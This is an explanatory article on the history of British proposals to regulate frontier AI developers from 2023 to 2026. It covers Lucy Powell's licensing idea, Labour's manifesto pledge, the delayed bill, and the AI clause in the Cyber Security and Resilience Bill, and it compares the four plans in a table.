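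The technology secretary, Chloe Smith, took a firmer line in the Commons on 19 July, calling the white paper's approach "proportionate and flexible" and saying that businesses had welcomed it. When Alan Brown of the Scottish National Party urged her to legislate as the EU was doing, she replied that he was "telling the wrong story". When Labour's Alex Davies-Jones asked about criminals who clone people's voices, Smith pointed to existing regulators and the Online Safety Bill. She would not even promise a bill to give regulators a duty to have regard to the white paper's principles. Hansard's *Wednesday 19th July 2023* (2023) records no mention of licensing in the exchange on AI, so Smith was not replying to Powell's proposal.

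The next day her junior minister, Paul Scully, did not rule out licences. An MP, citing Sunak's evidence to the Liaison Committee, had asked what the department was doing to implement "reporting" and "licensing" of large training runs. Scully answered in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the government was still analysing a range of guard rails, as Sunak had told the committee. He wrote that these "could include" new measures for both reporting and licensing, but that the government would have to evaluate any proposal rigorously first.

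Scully made no commitment, but the government was considering a kind of licence only six weeks after Powell suggested one. The white paper it was defending contained no such licence. When Sarah Montague had asked Powell on the World at One whether ministers were already doing what she wanted, they were at least thinking about it. Scully's version was narrower than Powell's because it would have applied to large training runs, not to every large language model. That would have spared most small companies and universities if ministers set the threshold high enough.

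The government did not adopt licensing. In his October speech Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and in November ministers turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. The institute could tell ministers what a model was able to do, but it could not refuse a developer permission to build or release one. Later in November, Camrose told the Communications and Digital Committee that existing regulators could regulate AI most effectively because they understood the context they worked in. He acknowledged that the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but defended its content.

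In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. The government kept existing regulators in charge but accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding requirements. It said it would legislate only when it understood the risks better. In a report that month, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported the government's overall approach but said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies, and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models.

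## How Labour's later plans for a frontier AI law compared

After 2023 Labour still wanted to regulate the companies that build AI models, but it stopped suggesting they should need permission. It promised binding requirements instead, such as testing and reporting. By December 2026, more than two years after winning power, it had not introduced a bill on the most powerful models, and its business secretary was arguing against one.

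### From a licence to a duty to report

On 13 June 2023, eight days after Powell's interview, Starmer said at London Tech Week, an annual industry conference, that foundation AI needed regulation and that Britain should move faster on it. He sided with Powell against the white paper, which proposed regulating only the uses of AI, but he did not commit Labour to a particular method.

In September Starmer made Powell shadow leader of the House of Commons and gave technology policy to Peter Kyle. Labour's plans then became more specific. At the government's AI Safety Summit that November, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, but only voluntarily. Kyle told the BBC in February 2024 that Labour would replace this arrangement with a statutory code and require companies to share their test results. Companies planning to build a system above a certain level of capability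 would also have to tell the government and test the system under independent oversight.

The duty to tell the government was a form of registration. Like Powell's licence, it would have applied before a company built its model, but the company would not have had to wait for approval. Kyle's version therefore avoided the hardest question about licensing, which was what a developer could prove about a model that did not exist yet. However, a government alarmed by a company's plans would have needed some other power to stop them. Kyle also still needed a threshold for the duty, and a model's capability is harder to predict than the computing power used to train it.

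Chi Onwurah, a shadow science minister, promised the same month that Labour would introduce binding rules for a small group of companies. The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election similarly pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Limiting the rules to a few companies addressed the complaint that a licence might crush start-ups. The pledge did not define "most powerful" or list any duties. It did not strictly rule out a licence, which would also be binding, but nothing Kyle or Onwurah had said suggested that Labour planned one.

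After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024 set out the new government's plans for legislation. In it, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills included a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but no AI bill, and nobody at the time presented the cyber security bill as a way to regulate AI developers.

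### Why no bill followed

Kyle, by then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. The law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill. They wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration, which opposed strict AI rules, and they feared that legislation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs had raised much the same fear about investment in 2023, in response to Sunak. By June 2025 the reason for the delay had changed to Kyle's wish for a single comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Combining the two subjects made a quick law less likely, because peers and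 ministers had just spent months fighting over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work.

Powell had a minor part in this period. As Leader of the House of Commons from July 2024 until September 2025, she was responsible for organising the government's business there, but Kyle was in charge of AI policy.

Officials under Starmer reportedly continued to work on compulsory testing before release, but the work lapsed in 2026 without producing a bill that would have settled whether models had to pass the tests. If a company had to submit its model but could release it whatever the result, testing would have been a binding requirement. If the model had to pass, the plan would have amounted to product authorisation, as with a medicine, and restored much of what Powell had suggested.

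Meanwhile, Labour ministers defended a position close to the one they had inherited. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the Lords, described a "context-based approach", in which each sector's regulators oversee AI where people use it. Conservative ministers had made the same case for the white paper in 2023.

The quotation comes from *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 essay by oliritchie, a Labour supporter who writes about AI regulation. In it, oliritchie urged Andy Burnham, Starmer's likely successor, to keep the manifesto pledge, while conceding that it had rested heavily on hypothetical capabilities when Labour made it. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and Anthropic's executives had decided which businesses could use it first. The AI Security Institute had examined the model, but the British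 government had no formal say in the decision.

oliritchie wanted a new regulator for the largest models and compulsory testing before release. Most leading developers had already accepted such testing in voluntary principles agreed at Seoul in 2024, so the law would mainly enforce a promise they had made. The essay also argued that one rule for developers could replace many for their customers. A regulator that wants models to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards can ask a few companies that know how to do this, or it can ask thousands of businesses that do not. The essay also listed "potentially blocking some models from being built at all" among the possible remedies. A regulator with that power would be fairly close to Powell's licensing authority, at least for the most dangerous models.

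### Burnham's government

Burnham became prime minister in 2026 and gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. AI got more attention as a result, but ministers did not agree on a law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early October they were still struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

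Narayan set out the government's approach at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said, but the government would not rely on law alone, and no single country could deal with the problem. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

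Powell had chosen medicines and nuclear power as her examples, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it starts. The factory inspectors enforced rules in mills that were already running, and owners did not need their permission to open one. Narayan's example also supports the state hiring experts first and adding legal powers later. It does not support doing without those powers, because the inspectors of 1833 had a right to enter factories. The AI Security Institute examines models by agreement.

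That agreement took ministers several weeks of negotiation with AI companies and the US government, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament the same day. They wanted to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The institute had more than 100 technical specialists, who were then testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks, but did not propose making tests compulsory.

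Most of the measures Narayan announced would strengthen the government's own defences. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and ministers would extend the work. Officials would plan for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, caused serious harm. Only one measure involved changing the law. The government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal better with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting.

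### The clause in the cyber security bill

The bill is mainly about protecting essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water, from cyber attacks. Some peers had already tried to use it for AI. In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), published in August, Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, propose adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's text.

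On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled its own amendment, which had a modest stated aim. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

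Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, read it as much broader. On that reading, ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and punish those that refused. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the law might cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers to an essential service.

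The two descriptions are compatible because the clause would let ministers make the rules later. Those rules could require only reports of serious incidents, or they could go as far as Smith feared.

Smith accepted that AI carried real risks and that the government had a role in reducing them, but objected to how little scrutiny the clause would get. Ministers had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which Smith expected to leave a single day, 26 October, for serious debate. Secondary legislation will not fully make up for this, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject it as a whole. Consultation may improve the rules, but it gives a say to companies and campaigners rather than to MPs.

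Some Labour MPs thought powers to inspect and test were too weak. Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. *Alex Sobel's amendment* calls these "last-resort powers". Unlike a licence, they would let a developer build and release a model freely, and the state would step in only once something had gone badly wrong. They would also do little about an open-weight model running on computers abroad.

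The bill was close to completion by late November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

Even on the broadest reading, the clause would leave much of the manifesto pledge undelivered. It reaches developers through essential services, so it might not cover a model that no such service used. On 18 November, a month after ministers tabled the clause, a Commons committee with a Labour majority published a list of ten gaps in British protections. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) included among them the lack of safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting, a power to stop and statutory powers for access to models. It also identified a lack of controls on training and on companies' internal use of models.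 A licence to build would fill that last gap, which was among the reasons Anderljung and colleagues had given in 2023 for not relying on checks at release.

### Access to American models

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on BBC television on 6 December. He was discussing a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, not licensing, and called it counter-productive. He warned of the danger if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He said that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). He also argued that a British law could do only so much because development was concentrated in America and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government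 resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. Learning about such abilities before release gives a government time to prepare.

Reynolds's claim that there would be no one to regulate is the weakest part of his case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though an American company owns it. More importantly, a law can apply to any company that sells in Britain, wherever it builds its models, as medicines law does. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

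The risk to access is more serious, because a company can refuse those terms and leave. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the European Union, which has a general AI law, the figure was 11 per cent. The gap suggests that European rules delay or prevent some releases, but not that they drive developers away. Britain had delays without any such law, so there are clearly other causes. However, the figures cover all releases and do not show whether Europe missed the most capable models, the ones that concern Reynolds. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying out.

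Britain could lose access to AI models even without passing a law. oliritchie pointed out that the US government blocked people outside America from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and that Britain could do nothing about it. Supporters of regulation can cite this as evidence that avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. Reynolds could answer that it shows how easily the US government could punish Britain for a law it disliked.

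The essay conceded that access to a model sometimes protects people. If an American model helped someone cause a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain whether or not Britain had banned the model, and the same model might have helped British scientists find a cure. But oliritchie thought that this argument applied only to the most severe international risks, and that defending against a virus was much harder than making one. By contrast, keeping out a chatbot that will discuss sex with a child protects British children.

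To protect the institute's access to models, oliritchie proposed keeping the institute separate from the regulator, with strict limits on what the two could share, as in financial services. The essay warned that voluntary access might fail anyway as models became more dangerous. A company that learned of a serious risk from the institute and still released the model might face a negligence claim, which would give it a reason not to consult the institute.

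Reynolds's objection is much stronger against a licence, which delays a model by design, than against a duty to test. A testing duty need not delay a release if the company already gives the institute its models beforehand, as several do. Compulsion would then change little unless a company refused. The week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. A norm would avoid a confrontation with American companies, but would let them decide whether to submit their models.

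### The four plans side by side

| | Powell's idea (2023) | Manifesto pledge (2024) | Lapsed testing plan | Cyber bill clause (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Builders of large language models, with no threshold | A "handful" of companies developing the most powerful models | Unknown | AI suppliers to essential services, including foreign ones, on Smith's reading |
| Permission before building | Yes | Not promised | Unknown | None reported |
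| Permission before release | Unclear; she also spoke of checks before release | Not promised | Unknown; depends on whether a model had to pass | None reported |
| What a company must show | Unknown, though she mentioned training data and bias | Unknown; Kyle had earlier proposed test results | Test results; standard unknown | Left to later rules |
| Who enforces | Unknown; perhaps an arm's-length body | Unknown | Unknown | Ministers, on Smith's reading |
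| Legal status | Suggestion in interviews | Pledge with no bill | Never introduced as a bill | Government amendment of 19 October 2026 to a bill in its final stages on 24 November |

Labour's purpose changed along with its legal method. Powell wanted to inspect models largely because of bias, surveillance and the use of other people's data. Narayan's statement on the cyber bill was about attacks and loss of control, and a clause built around essential services would not normally help someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool. The later plans were better suited to the harms they addressed than Powell's proposal was to its own, because it is easier to test a model for hacking ability than for bias.

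The plans would also apply to different companies. An American developer that trains abroad and sells in Britain would fall outside a licence that covered only building in Britain, but the 2026 clause might reach it through a British power company that used its model. A university training a small language model would need a licence under Powell's literal wording, but the manifesto pledge would not cover it. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model would not be among the handful of companies in the manifesto, but under the 2026 clause, as Smith reads it, a single contract with an energy supplier could bring it within the law.
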